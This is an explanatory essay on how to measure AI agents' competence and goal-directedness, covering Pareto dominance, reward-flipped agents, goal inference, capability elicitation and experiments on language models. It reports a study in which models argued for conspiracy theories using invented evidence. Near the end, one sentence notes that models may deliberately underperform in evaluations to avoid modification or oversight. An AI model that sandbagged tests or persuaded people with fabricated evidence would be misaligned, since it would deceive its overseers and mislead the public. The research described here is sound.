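Mexico dominates Brazil, and Sri Lanka dominates China. The other eight pairs are unranked. South Africa, for example, was richer than Sri Lanka, but its life expectancy was 16 years shorter. Anyone who wants to rank all five countries has to decide how much income matters relative to life expectancy.

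### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

The more goals we consider, the harder it is for one agent to dominate another, and with enough goals, dominance disappears. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy dominates it. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, but Leike and Hutter later proved the same of every policy, even one that does nothing, so Pareto optimality doesn't set AIXI apart.

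Suppose someone claims that a clever policy dominates a foolish one. After some series of observations and rewards, the two policies must choose different actions, or they would always score the same. We can build an environment that reproduces this series exactly, then gives the maximum reward forever if the agent takes the foolish policy's next action and nothing forever if it takes any other. The foolish policy does better in this environment, so the clever one doesn't dominate it.

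Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because they protect a policy against its rivals. A program for one has to store only a finite series of events and one action, so the environment is computable even if the policy isn't. It also needs only a finite number of internal states, so excluding more complicated environments wouldn't help. Buddy environments resemble the hell in the dogmatic prior, but here their weight is irrelevant, because a single environment can prevent dominance even if everyone thinks it is very unlikely.

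Blackwell's theorem can rank some experiments for every decision problem, even though no policy beats another in every environment, because Blackwell's decision-makers know their goal and can use the same test result differently for different goals. Extra information or options can't hurt someone who knows the goal and uses them well. A policy in a buddy environment gets no warning about which action will bring the reward, and two buddy environments can look identical until it is too late, so a fixed way of behaving will always be wrong for some goal.

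Dominance is still useful over a limited set of goals. People who care only about the four goals in the first table can all reject C, even if they weight those goals differently and so disagree about whether A or B is better. Adding a buddy environment for C, which rewards an agent just for doing what C does, would overturn this result, but hardly anyone wants to reward that.

Testers also have to measure the success rates, and a single unlucky result can hide dominance. On the fourth goal, A succeeds 20 percent of the time and C 10 percent. If each agent made ten attempts, C would get more successes than A about one time in six. A tester who relied on these results would wrongly conclude that A doesn't dominate C. Adding more goals makes a misleading result more likely, so testers need more attempts at each goal when the list is long.

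Dominance is harder to judge if we add a fifth goal, which is to fail at the first. If the agents behave as before, A achieves this goal only 10 percent of the time and C achieves it 50 percent of the time, so A no longer dominates C. But if A can understand the new goal and fail on purpose, it might achieve it every time. So whether A dominates C can depend on whether the table records what the agents happen to do or what they could do if they pursued each goal.

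## Competent agents that pursue a different goal

Suppose a machine's only final goal is to make paperclips. It designs better factories, finds cheaper steel and outwits its competitors, but it never makes a staple. It would score zero on a test that counted staples, yet few people would call it stupid, because the test measures success at a goal it doesn't have. Universal intelligence can underrate agents in the same way, because it scores every agent by reward, including agents whose goal isn't reward.

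### An agent that sees rewards backwards

Some agents with low scores are clearly skilled at getting low scores. Alexander and Hutter's symmetric reference machine, on which swapping rewards and punishments never changes an environment's complexity, makes this idea precise. Alexander and Hutter define the *dual* of an agent $\pi$ as the agent that acts as $\pi$ would if every reward so far had the opposite sign:

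$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid \bar{s})$$

Here $a$ is the next action, $s$ is the history so far, and $\bar{s}$ is the same history with the sign of every reward flipped.

Suppose a game has ten rounds and two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 0.1 and the right button gives −0.1. In the mirror-image game, the rewards are swapped. A simple learner starts on the left, stays with a button after a positive reward, and switches after a negative one. Its dual also starts on the left, but stays after a negative reward and switches after a positive one.

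| Agent | Total when left pays | Total when right pays | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Learner's dual | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
| Always presses left | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Alexander and Hutter prove that the same pattern holds for universal intelligence on a symmetric machine, so that $\Upsilon(\bar{\pi}) = -\Upsilon(\pi)$. The proof has four steps:

1. Put the dual in the mirror image of an environment. It sees the flipped rewards as the original agent would see the ordinary ones, so it acts just as the original does in the ordinary environment. Every reward it actually receives has the opposite sign, as with the 1.0 and −1.0 in the table.
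2. The mirror image of a mirror image is the original environment. The dual's expected reward in any environment is therefore the negative of what the original agent would earn in the mirror image, as with the −0.8 and 0.8.
3. A symmetric machine gives an environment and its mirror image the same weight.
4. Add up the weighted rewards. Replacing every environment with its mirror image only changes the order of the list, so the dual's total is the negative of the original's.

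An agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly zero. Flipping the signs of the rewards doesn't change its behavior, so it is its own dual. Because an agent and its dual have opposite scores, its score must be zero.

Alexander and Hutter also argue informally that any measure of average performance should have this symmetry. Their example is an agent that tosses a coin at the start of each game and plays as $\pi$ if it lands heads or as the dual of $\pi$ if it lands tails. Swapping heads and tails turns this agent into its dual, but the two versions don't differ meaningfully, so they should score the same. An agent and its dual shouldn't share any score except zero, since one uses its ingenuity to seek rewards and the other to seek punishments. The coin-tossing agent should therefore score zero, which requires the scores of $\pi$ and its dual to cancel.

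### Treating consistent failure as skill

If negative scores can reflect skill, we could use the absolute value of the score. In the true-or-false test that Alexander and Hutter use as an analogy, someone guessing on 20 questions would get them all wrong about once in a million attempts, which is as rare as getting them all right. They quote Socrates making a similar point in Plato's *Lesser Hippias*: an ignorant person who wants to lie will sometimes tell the truth by accident, but a wise one can lie every time.

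As Alexander and Hutter point out, an agent known to have a negative score could still be useful, since its owner could flip the rewards before passing them on. But the owner might not be able to tell which agents have negative scores. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine for which no program can always determine whether an agent's score is positive or negative, even when the score isn't zero.

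The analogy depends on the test having two possible answers per question. With four, consistent failure is much weaker evidence of skill, because a guesser would get all 20 questions wrong about once in 315 attempts but all 20 right only about once in a trillion.

A more serious problem is that agents get no credit under the absolute value for pursuing something unrelated to reward. Suppose the button game also has a lamp that stays lit only if the presses follow a complicated pattern. One agent works out the pattern and keeps the lamp lit, ignoring its rewards. Its gains when left is rewarded cancel its losses when right is rewarded, so its total and the absolute value are both zero. The paperclip maker would also score zero if it ignored reward, as would a machine that does nothing. WorstFish would get credit under the absolute value only if someone rebuilt the program to receive the result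 as a reward and learn to avoid winning.

### Inferring a goal from behavior

A tester can score the paperclip maker by the paperclips it makes, but first has to know that paperclips are its goal. If an agent follows instructions, the tester can give it a goal. Otherwise, the tester has to work out the goal, usually from the agent's behavior.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's construction. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) applies this distinction to three examples. Physics is more useful for a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. For a thermostat, the mechanical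 description "heat when it's too cold" and the intentional description "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. For the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo, a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if they describe it by its responses to inputs, and an agent if they describe it by what it optimizes. Starting with even odds, the probability that a system with behavior $h$ is an agent is

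$$P(\text{agent} \mid h) = \frac{M_g(h)}{M_g(h)+M_d(h)}$$

where $M_g(h)$ is the average probability of that behavior across the possible agents, and $M_d(h)$ is the average across the possible devices.

They tested this with a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons, and compared two explanations of its movement. A device would choose its next move based on its last move and what was in front of it, while an agent would head for one of the balloons but sometimes make mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 100 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to one that it was an agent.

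In another case, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The odds still favored an agent by almost 100,000 to one, because the balloon was hard to reach just by reacting to walls. The clumsy route was therefore stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect one. This helps in measuring competence, because a tester can conclude that the triangle was trying to reach the blue balloon and then mark it down for taking 30 unnecessary steps.

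Whether something is classified as an agent depends on which goals the tester considers. One triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then changed course for the green one. The triangle looked like a device if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but overwhelmingly like an agent if they could switch. Another triangle turned whenever it met a wall. Orseau and colleagues classified it as a device, but avoiding walls wasn't one of their four candidate goals. They accept this dependence and call their definition of agency relative to the observer.

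### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, replaces the choice between agents and devices with a sliding scale. It asks how much better we can predict an agent's actions by supposing that it cares about a particular utility function $U$ than by supposing that it acts at random. For a single decision with $n$ possible actions, the formula is

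$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbf{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

The model policy $\pi_\beta$ chooses each action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbf{E}[U \mid a,s]}$. If $\beta$ is zero, it acts at random. As $\beta$ grows, it more strongly favors the actions with the highest expected utility, and if $\beta$ is negative, it favors those with the lowest. The formula uses the $\beta$ that best predicts the real agent's actions. Among policies with the same average utility, a policy of this form is the most random, so using it adds as few assumptions as possible about the agent beyond its average utility.

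MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the formula with a mouse that smells cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best model has a $\beta$ of about 0.69, which gives an 80 percent probability that the mouse goes toward the cheese. The average logarithm of the model's predictions is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2$, or −0.50 using natural logarithms. Random guessing gives $\log 0.5$, or −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

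A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a model with a negative $\beta$ predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues think this makes sense for judging whether the mouse's results could be an accident. They mention that we could add a minus sign to the scores of agents that do worse than random. Choosing between the signed and unsigned scores is then like choosing between Alexander and Hutter's score and its absolute value.

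The score also depends on how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues used a grid with a cliff and enlarged the target from one square to four, each time testing a policy that was optimal for that target. The scores fell as the target grew, since many policies would do well on an easy goal. They then had a program search for the utility function that best predicted each policy, and the scores based on those functions stayed high. The policies headed for the nearest target squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares predicted their behavior better than the original, which valued every target square.

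Without limits, such a search can find a perfect goal for almost anything. Any policy that never acts at random is maximally goal-directed toward taking the actions it takes. Similarly, a falling rock scores perfectly if the goal is to land where it landed. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence about chosen variables, such as where the cheese ends up. A low score might mean only that the tester chose the wrong variables.

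The tester also has to decide how specific the goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese at all, or to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. This choice affects how competent the agent looks, since a player who wins narrowly has fully achieved the first goal but failed at the second. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score reflects how well a chosen model fits the system. The score does depend on the model, but further tests can still rule out some goals. If we replace the cheese with bread and the mouse eats it just as eagerly, it probably didn't want cheese in particular.

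### One choice, three explanations

These methods assume a fairly simple relationship between an agent's actions and its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a *planner* $p$, which includes all its skills and biases and turns $R$ into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

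Suppose someone chooses left over right. The table gives three explanations that fit equally well.

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | How well the choice worked |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Takes the preferred option | As well as possible |
| Right | Takes the less preferred option | As badly as possible |
| Neither | Goes left by reflex | Nothing to score |

The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever reward function it receives. So knowing what an agent would do in every possible situation doesn't rule out any reward function.

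If we don't know how rational an agent is, we can't determine from its behavior, however long we watch, whether it wanted to go left and succeeded or wanted to go right and failed. So if we score agents by their own goals, the same behavior can count as perfect competence or total incompetence. This ambiguity is worse than the usual ones in inferring goals. Doubling all of an agent's rewards doesn't change what is best for it, so failing to notice the doubling is harmless, and we can often resolve other ambiguities by watching a rational agent in more environments.

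### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's choices isn't enough to identify its goal, even though wanting left and choosing left sounds simpler than wanting right and always choosing the opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann give two reasons for this, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest program.

Some silly explanations of an agent's behavior are about as simple as any explanation can be. Any planner and reward function that produce a policy must contain enough information to specify it, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But we can turn the policy into an explanation with only a few extra lines of code. We can say that the agent wants nothing and follows the policy by reflex, or that it wants only to do what the policy prescribes and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Both explanations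 are therefore close to the minimum length.

The second is that we can reverse any sensible explanation by flipping the signs of the rewards and having the planner pursue the opposite of the rewards it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so the behavior is the same, and describing them takes very little code. If they add 5 bits, a simplicity prior favors the original explanation by 32 to 1. More observation never improves those odds, because both explanations predict the same behavior. The reversed version could even be simpler in a different programming language, just as a different reference machine can change which agent counts as more intelligent.

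Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account of a real person is considerably more complex than the silly ones. It would have to separate bias from preference in every choice. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of this bias for each product and person.

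This part of the argument is weaker. A complete account of someone's biases is complicated, but so is that person's behavior. If people's behavior really comes from pursuing their preferences imperfectly, the shortest program that reproduces it might already contain the sensible account. The reflex explanation would then be slightly longer, because it would have to include that program. The reversal would still be only a few bits longer than the sensible account.

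Orseau and colleagues face a related problem when they consider every possible program instead of small tables. A device can contain an interpreter that runs any agent's program, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of the interpreter to the description. They suggest also penalizing programs that take a long time to run, which would increase the penalty for some devices that run agents' programs. This helps to distinguish agents from devices, but reversing a planner and its reward takes hardly any extra computing time, so the penalty would barely affect that case.

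### Watching the agent in more settings

More observations can still rule out many goals if we assume the agent is reasonably competent. Suppose an apple is on the left and an orange is on the right, and someone goes left. If we swap the fruit and the person goes right, they probably wanted the apple rather than to go left. Varying the setting in this way is also how we would find out that the paperclip maker cares about paperclips and not about running a particular factory. It can't exclude someone who wants the orange but always chooses the wrong fruit, because that person would switch sides too.

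Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even a competent agent with a known goal can be hard to predict in a new setting. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each one works for its usual patients. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, and the system then has to treat patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two sets of beliefs can agree perfectly about the usual patients but differ about the new ones. Under the first set, the treatments have success rates of 20 and 80 percent for the new patients, so the system would choose the second treatment. Under the other set, the rates are 80 and 40 percent, so it would choose the first. The system's past behavior doesn't show which treatment it will choose.

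If the system chooses badly for the new patients, the cause may be a false belief it couldn't have corrected from its earlier experience. Its goal may be unchanged and its reasoning sound. Testing it on patients who take the second drug would show which treatment it prefers, but only in that setting.

### Looking inside

*Learning human preferences* uses "black-box" to mean knowing an agent's outputs in every circumstance. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to this kind of knowledge, so it does not settle whether looking inside the agent would help.

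We can't tell from WorstFish's code whether to describe it as wanting to lose, or as wanting to win and always choosing badly. A tester who only wants to measure skill can skip that question, because the program evaluates the moves accurately on both descriptions. A reflex that happened to produce the same moves in one game would not evaluate them at all.

Modern neural networks don't come with readable code, but researchers can look in a network's internal activity for what it represents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids with walls toward a marked square. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly and usually placed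 the model and its target close to their true positions.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each reconstructed map. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The figure was 88.4 percent in grids with few walls and 37.4 percent in the most maze-like ones. This suggests that many of the model's errors occurred because it represented the grid inaccurately, not because it failed to pursue the target.

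Some of these matches could be coincidences, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open grid. The model's moves also fit the real grid slightly better overall than the reconstructed one, so the probes miss some of what guides it. Arghal and colleagues' method helps separate mistaken beliefs from a lack of effort, but they had told the model where to go. Finding an unknown goal inside a network would be harder.

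In another test, Arghal and colleagues put a key in a grid that had no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of its attempts, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went toward the key. The model may have a slight preference for keys, in which case it is skillfully pursuing two goals. Or it may mistakenly expect keys to help, as they do in many games, in which case it has one goal and is making a mistake about how to reach it. The researchers suspect that associations from training are competing with the instructions.

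### Assuming some rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions* about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way to pursue it. They point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so people must already share some of these assumptions. A common one is that agents make random mistakes but choose better options more often. This excludes the person who wants to go right but always goes left. It works badly when mistakes are systematic, because a chess player who falls for the same trap in every game would seem to want to fall for it.

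Using such an assumption to measure competence can also be circular. If we choose the goal that makes an agent look most rational, the agent will seem good at achieving it. We can reduce this problem by inferring the goal from easy situations and measuring competence in hard ones. For example, we could see which balloon the triangle heads for in an open grid, then put it in a maze and count its steps. This method assumes that the triangle keeps the same goal in the maze, but it allows the triangle to score badly.

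Measuring an agent's competence requires weaker assumptions than learning what a person wants. A machine that serves a person has to know whether the person wants an outcome or its opposite, and confusing the two would be disastrous. A tester can often leave that question open, because reliably getting the worst result in a hard task may take as much skill as getting the best. The tester does have to exclude goals that any behavior would satisfy, such as "do whatever I do", for example by considering only goals about the outside world. People who disagree about the value of paperclips could accept that restriction and agree that an agent is good at making them. To decide whether it is more capable than an agent that makes staples, they would still need a common scale for the difficulty of the two goals.

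## What an agent could do if it tried

A machine that makes only paperclips might also be able to make excellent staples. We can't tell from its record, because it has never tried to make any. Since the early 20th century, philosophers have described such unused abilities with the *conditional analysis*, which holds that an agent can do whatever it would succeed at if it tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to AI models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). With this analysis, a tester can ask how good an agent is at achieving a goal it doesn't have.

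### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin imagine an expert named Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room, Kevin may make mistakes without having lost the ability. He may also sort every vase correctly without having the ability, if he has seen these vases before and remembers their labels. So performance can be worse or better than ability.

Harding and Sharadin's definition deals with both cases. A model can do X if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across many test questions whenever the best explanation of the output is that it aims at X. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing each word of the answer. They call aiming at X "trying", but they don't assume that models have intentions.

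One proposed way to check whether a model is trying to answer a question is to change the question. Suppose a model is told to output 57 whatever the question is, and is then asked for 23 + 34. Its answer happens to be correct. If the tester changes 23 to 24, the model still outputs 57, whereas a model that was adding would output 58. Now suppose the model was told instead to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to output 57. If the tester rewords the question as "the sum of 23 and 34", a model that was adding would output 57 again, but this one probably won't. Under this test, an output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when something relevant to X changes and stays the same when something irrelevant does.

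This check can't distinguish a model that adds badly from one that is good at finding one less than the sum, which is the usual ambiguity in inferring goals from behavior. Harding and Sharadin accept that researchers may therefore have to look inside the model. Some tasks also offer no irrelevant changes to make, such as translation, where almost any change to the original text should change the result.

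To measure an ability, the tester discards the outputs that aren't attempts and scores the rest. If a model declines 40 of 100 questions and gets 57 of the other 60 right, its ordinary score is 57 percent, but it succeeds in 95 percent of its attempts. A perfect score on only three attempts is very little evidence of ability. The attempts may also be a biased sample, since a model that declines all the difficult questions will look better than it is.

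### Getting a model to try

Evaluators use the term *elicitation* for getting a model to show what it can do. The simplest method is to change the prompt. In Harding and Sharadin's view, putting a few solved examples before a question helps mainly by making clear which task the model should attempt, while asking it to reason step by step raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Another method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. Developers often fine-tune models on human ratings to stop them from producing things like hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that this usually changes how often a model tries to produce such text but leaves its ability to do so intact, partly because a small amount of further training can undo the change.

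The obvious objection is that fine-tuning may create the ability it was supposed to reveal. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that before fine-tuning, a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical. They propose measuring how much a model has to learn:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's prediction error on training example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L$ is the finished model's average error on new examples. Both are measured in bits, and a guess between two equally likely labels has an error of 1 bit.

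Suppose a model can already tell praise from complaints in film reviews, but doesn't know whether to label praise A or B. It guesses on the first example and is right from then on, so it has learned 1 bit. A second model can't tell praise from complaints, and it guesses through 500 examples before it finds the pattern, so it has learned 500 bits. Both models end up with perfect scores, but only the first had the ability before seeing any examples.

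Experiments with real models fit this picture. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar standard, and that a single example is sometimes enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured the performance gap between models before and after full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent.

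This answers the objection well when the amounts are very small or very large. For amounts in between, someone has to decide how much training still counts as elicitation. A card player who learns a new game from one short explanation has acquired very little information, but people could disagree about whether that player could already play the game.

### Giving one model opposite goals

Legg and Hutter avoided stating goals in words because that would require the agent to understand language. Language models do understand instructions, so a tester can change the goal by changing a sentence, without changing any of the model's parameters. This makes it practical to test what one agent does when it pursues different ends.

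A good test would assign a goal, its opposite and an unrelated goal. The table gives invented success rates for four chess programs, each playing many games against an opponent that moves at random. The unrelated goal is to get a knight to a particular corner within 20 moves.

| Program | Told to win | Told to lose | Told to move the knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, follows instructions | 95% | 85% | 90% |
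| Weak, follows instructions | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Always plays to win | 98% | 0% | 10% |
| Moves at random | 8% | 8% | 10% |

No game is both a win and a loss, so if a program ignores its instructions, its success rates for winning and losing can't add up to more than 100 percent. The strong program's rates add up to 180 percent and the weak program's to 120 percent, so both must be adjusting their play to their instructions. The knight goal tests whether a program can do more than switch between winning and losing.

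The strong program dominates the weak one, so people can agree that it is more capable whichever of the three results they want. They can't all agree that it is more capable than the program that always plays to win, because that program wins slightly more often. That program's score of zero for losing shows that it doesn't follow the instruction to lose, but not whether it knows enough chess to lose on purpose.

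In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested conditions much like those in the first two columns. They asked 1,272 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with one of four models. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to invent evidence. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. The table shows the average change in points for three of the models.

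| Model | Rise when told to argue for | Fall when told to argue against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 41.4 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 39.4 |

Claude was best at raising belief and worst at lowering it, while Gemini was the reverse. The margins of error are several points wide, so this difference could be due to chance. The totals were nearly equal, which suggests that the three models had about the same control over what people believed.

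With the fourth model, GPT-5.2, belief instead fell by 14 points when the researchers told it to argue for a theory, because it followed the instruction in only about a fifth of those conversations and usually argued against the theory. This score is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5.2 could promote a conspiracy theory if it tried. Harding and Sharadin's procedure would use only the conversations in which the model did try, but it may have tried mainly with the more plausible theories.

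A model can also fail to adopt a harmless goal. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, asked seven models to answer 100 school mathematics questions as a student who is bad at mathematics and makes realistic mistakes. OpenAI's o1 got 99 percent right both with no instructions about a student and as the bad student. It often wrote in a hesitant style but still reached the correct answer. GPT-4 Turbo's score dropped only from 96.6 to 92 percent.

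Presumably o1 can get sums wrong on purpose, since anyone who knows the right answer can write down a different one. The instruction was also less direct than "get every answer wrong". The method of asking matters a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99 to 74 percent when it played the bad student, and to 27 percent when it also had to review its answer and revise it to suit the role. Tests that swap goals therefore measure both skill and willingness to take on the goal. High scores on every goal require both, but a low score could come from lacking either.

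### How much of its ability a model uses

A model may also accept a goal and pursue it half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from skill by measuring the skills that a task requires one at a time. They worked out how well each model would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compared this with how well it actually did:

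$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{predicted result} - \text{random result}}$$

A score of 1 means that the model used all of its measured ability, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

The tasks took place in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. In the first task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the readings had a typical error of 10 percent of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues measured the skill this requires by separately asking each model to estimate the height of a single block and recording its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, each time adding errors from that record to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest.

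With four blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimeters on average, and the best two make one of 17. Suppose a model measures the blocks well enough to average 16.8 but actually averages 16.2. Its score is its gain over random choice, 1.2, divided by the gain it could have made, 1.8, or 0.67. A second model that measures badly and could average at most 16.2 scores 1 for building equally tall towers. The score therefore reflects effort. Competence is measured by the predicted average, 16.8 for the first model and 16.2 for the second, which corresponds to what each model would do if it tried.

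In the first of three other tasks, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while the simulation replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The third combined all of this with measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. They ran each model 30 times per task for each number of blocks.

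Most of the models fell short of full effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the two measuring tasks their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, puts both models above 95 percent and GPT-4 above 70 percent. The post argues that the test was already too easy to show whether later models are more goal-directed, which seems right.

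The shortfall came largely from too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got a reading of 11.32 centimeters for one, although no block was taller than 10. It wrote that it should probably measure again but didn't, and built a poor tower.

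Conversation length wasn't the main cause of the results, although models often get worse as a conversation grows longer. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the steps one by one in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of the predicted result.

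The method assumes that models try hard on the short tasks. If a model is careless there too, the prediction will be too low, and the model will seem to be using all of its ability. The method also assumes that the model knows how to combine the steps, though the transcripts suggest this was rarely a problem. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, in which case a model that stops measuring early might be competently pursuing brevity.

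### How often, and under what conditions

To apply the definition, we have to decide what success rate counts as "reliably." *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets one threshold above which a model can solve a problem reliably, and another, close to zero, below which success is practically impossible. Many problems fall between the two. If a model solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts, it has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. That may be enough for a mathematician who can check each proof by computer, but it is useless to a surgeon. The right threshold depends on how much harm a failure would do, so people with different goals will choose different ones.

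*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items, whether or not the system is trying to do well. This sensibly avoids giving much weight to a single failure, which might come from an ambiguous question or a scoring error. But WorstFish, the bot built to lose at chess, performs very stably, so this definition would count it as incapable of winning.

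The test also needs a standard for its conditions, because the same prompt may suit one model and hold another back. Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing each model under the conditions where it does best, as long as it is still attempting the task. That rules out a prompt that contains the answer, because the model would only be copying. It is harder to say whether a prompt may explain the method in detail.

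Sometimes a condition is hard to distinguish from a change of goal. In another of Costello and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 11.9 points, but by only 4.6 points when the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. Part of the drop came from the model trying less, since it failed to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of conversations. Even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64 percent of its earlier effect. Someone who wants to persuade people by any means would say the instruction hid some of the model's ability, while someone who wants to persuade them honestly would say only the test with the instruction measured the right ability.

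Another problem is that, as Arghal and colleagues note, models may deliberately do worse in evaluations than they could, arguably to avoid modification or oversight.

### Agents that can't try

The conditional analysis has a well-known difficulty with agents that are unable to try. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say it had lost the ability. On one repair, which they borrow from other philosophers, an agent has the ability if it could attempt some *other* action that would bring about the result. For example, a nervous dancer who stumbles when trying to dance might dance well by trying to follow the music.

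WorstFish raises the same difficulty because it has no setting for winning. Changing one comparison in its code would give it that goal. A random mover would need a whole chess engine added, and the skill would then come from the engine. "If it tried" therefore means "after a change that supplies the goal and as little else as possible". The same standard separates elicitation from teaching.

The conditional account makes competence independent of the agent's *own* goal. The paperclip maker can be good at making staples, and WorstFish can be good at winning, whatever either pursues when left alone. But competence still depends on the tester's goal, because every trial needs a rule for what counts as success. In the experiment with four models, Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they were to share it. After models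 argued against the theories, the share of participants who would post in support of them fell by 23.9 percentage points. When told to argue for the theories, Claude raised that share by only 8.8 points and Grok by 8.5, and neither rise was statistically significant. Measured by private belief, these two models were about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, but measured by what people would say in public, they were much worse at promoting them.

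## Measures that name no goal: empowerment and average power

We could avoid choosing a rule for success by measuring how much an agent can affect what happens next, whatever it wants to happen. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed such a measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They noticed that money gives a person more options, much as high status does for a chimpanzee and sugar does for a bacterium. Strategy in the board game Othello improved greatly once players began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. Klyubin and colleagues wanted one quantity to cover all these cases.

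### Counting distinguishable futures

They treat an agent's actions as messages that travel through the world to the agent's own sensors. *Empowerment* is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information it can carry:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

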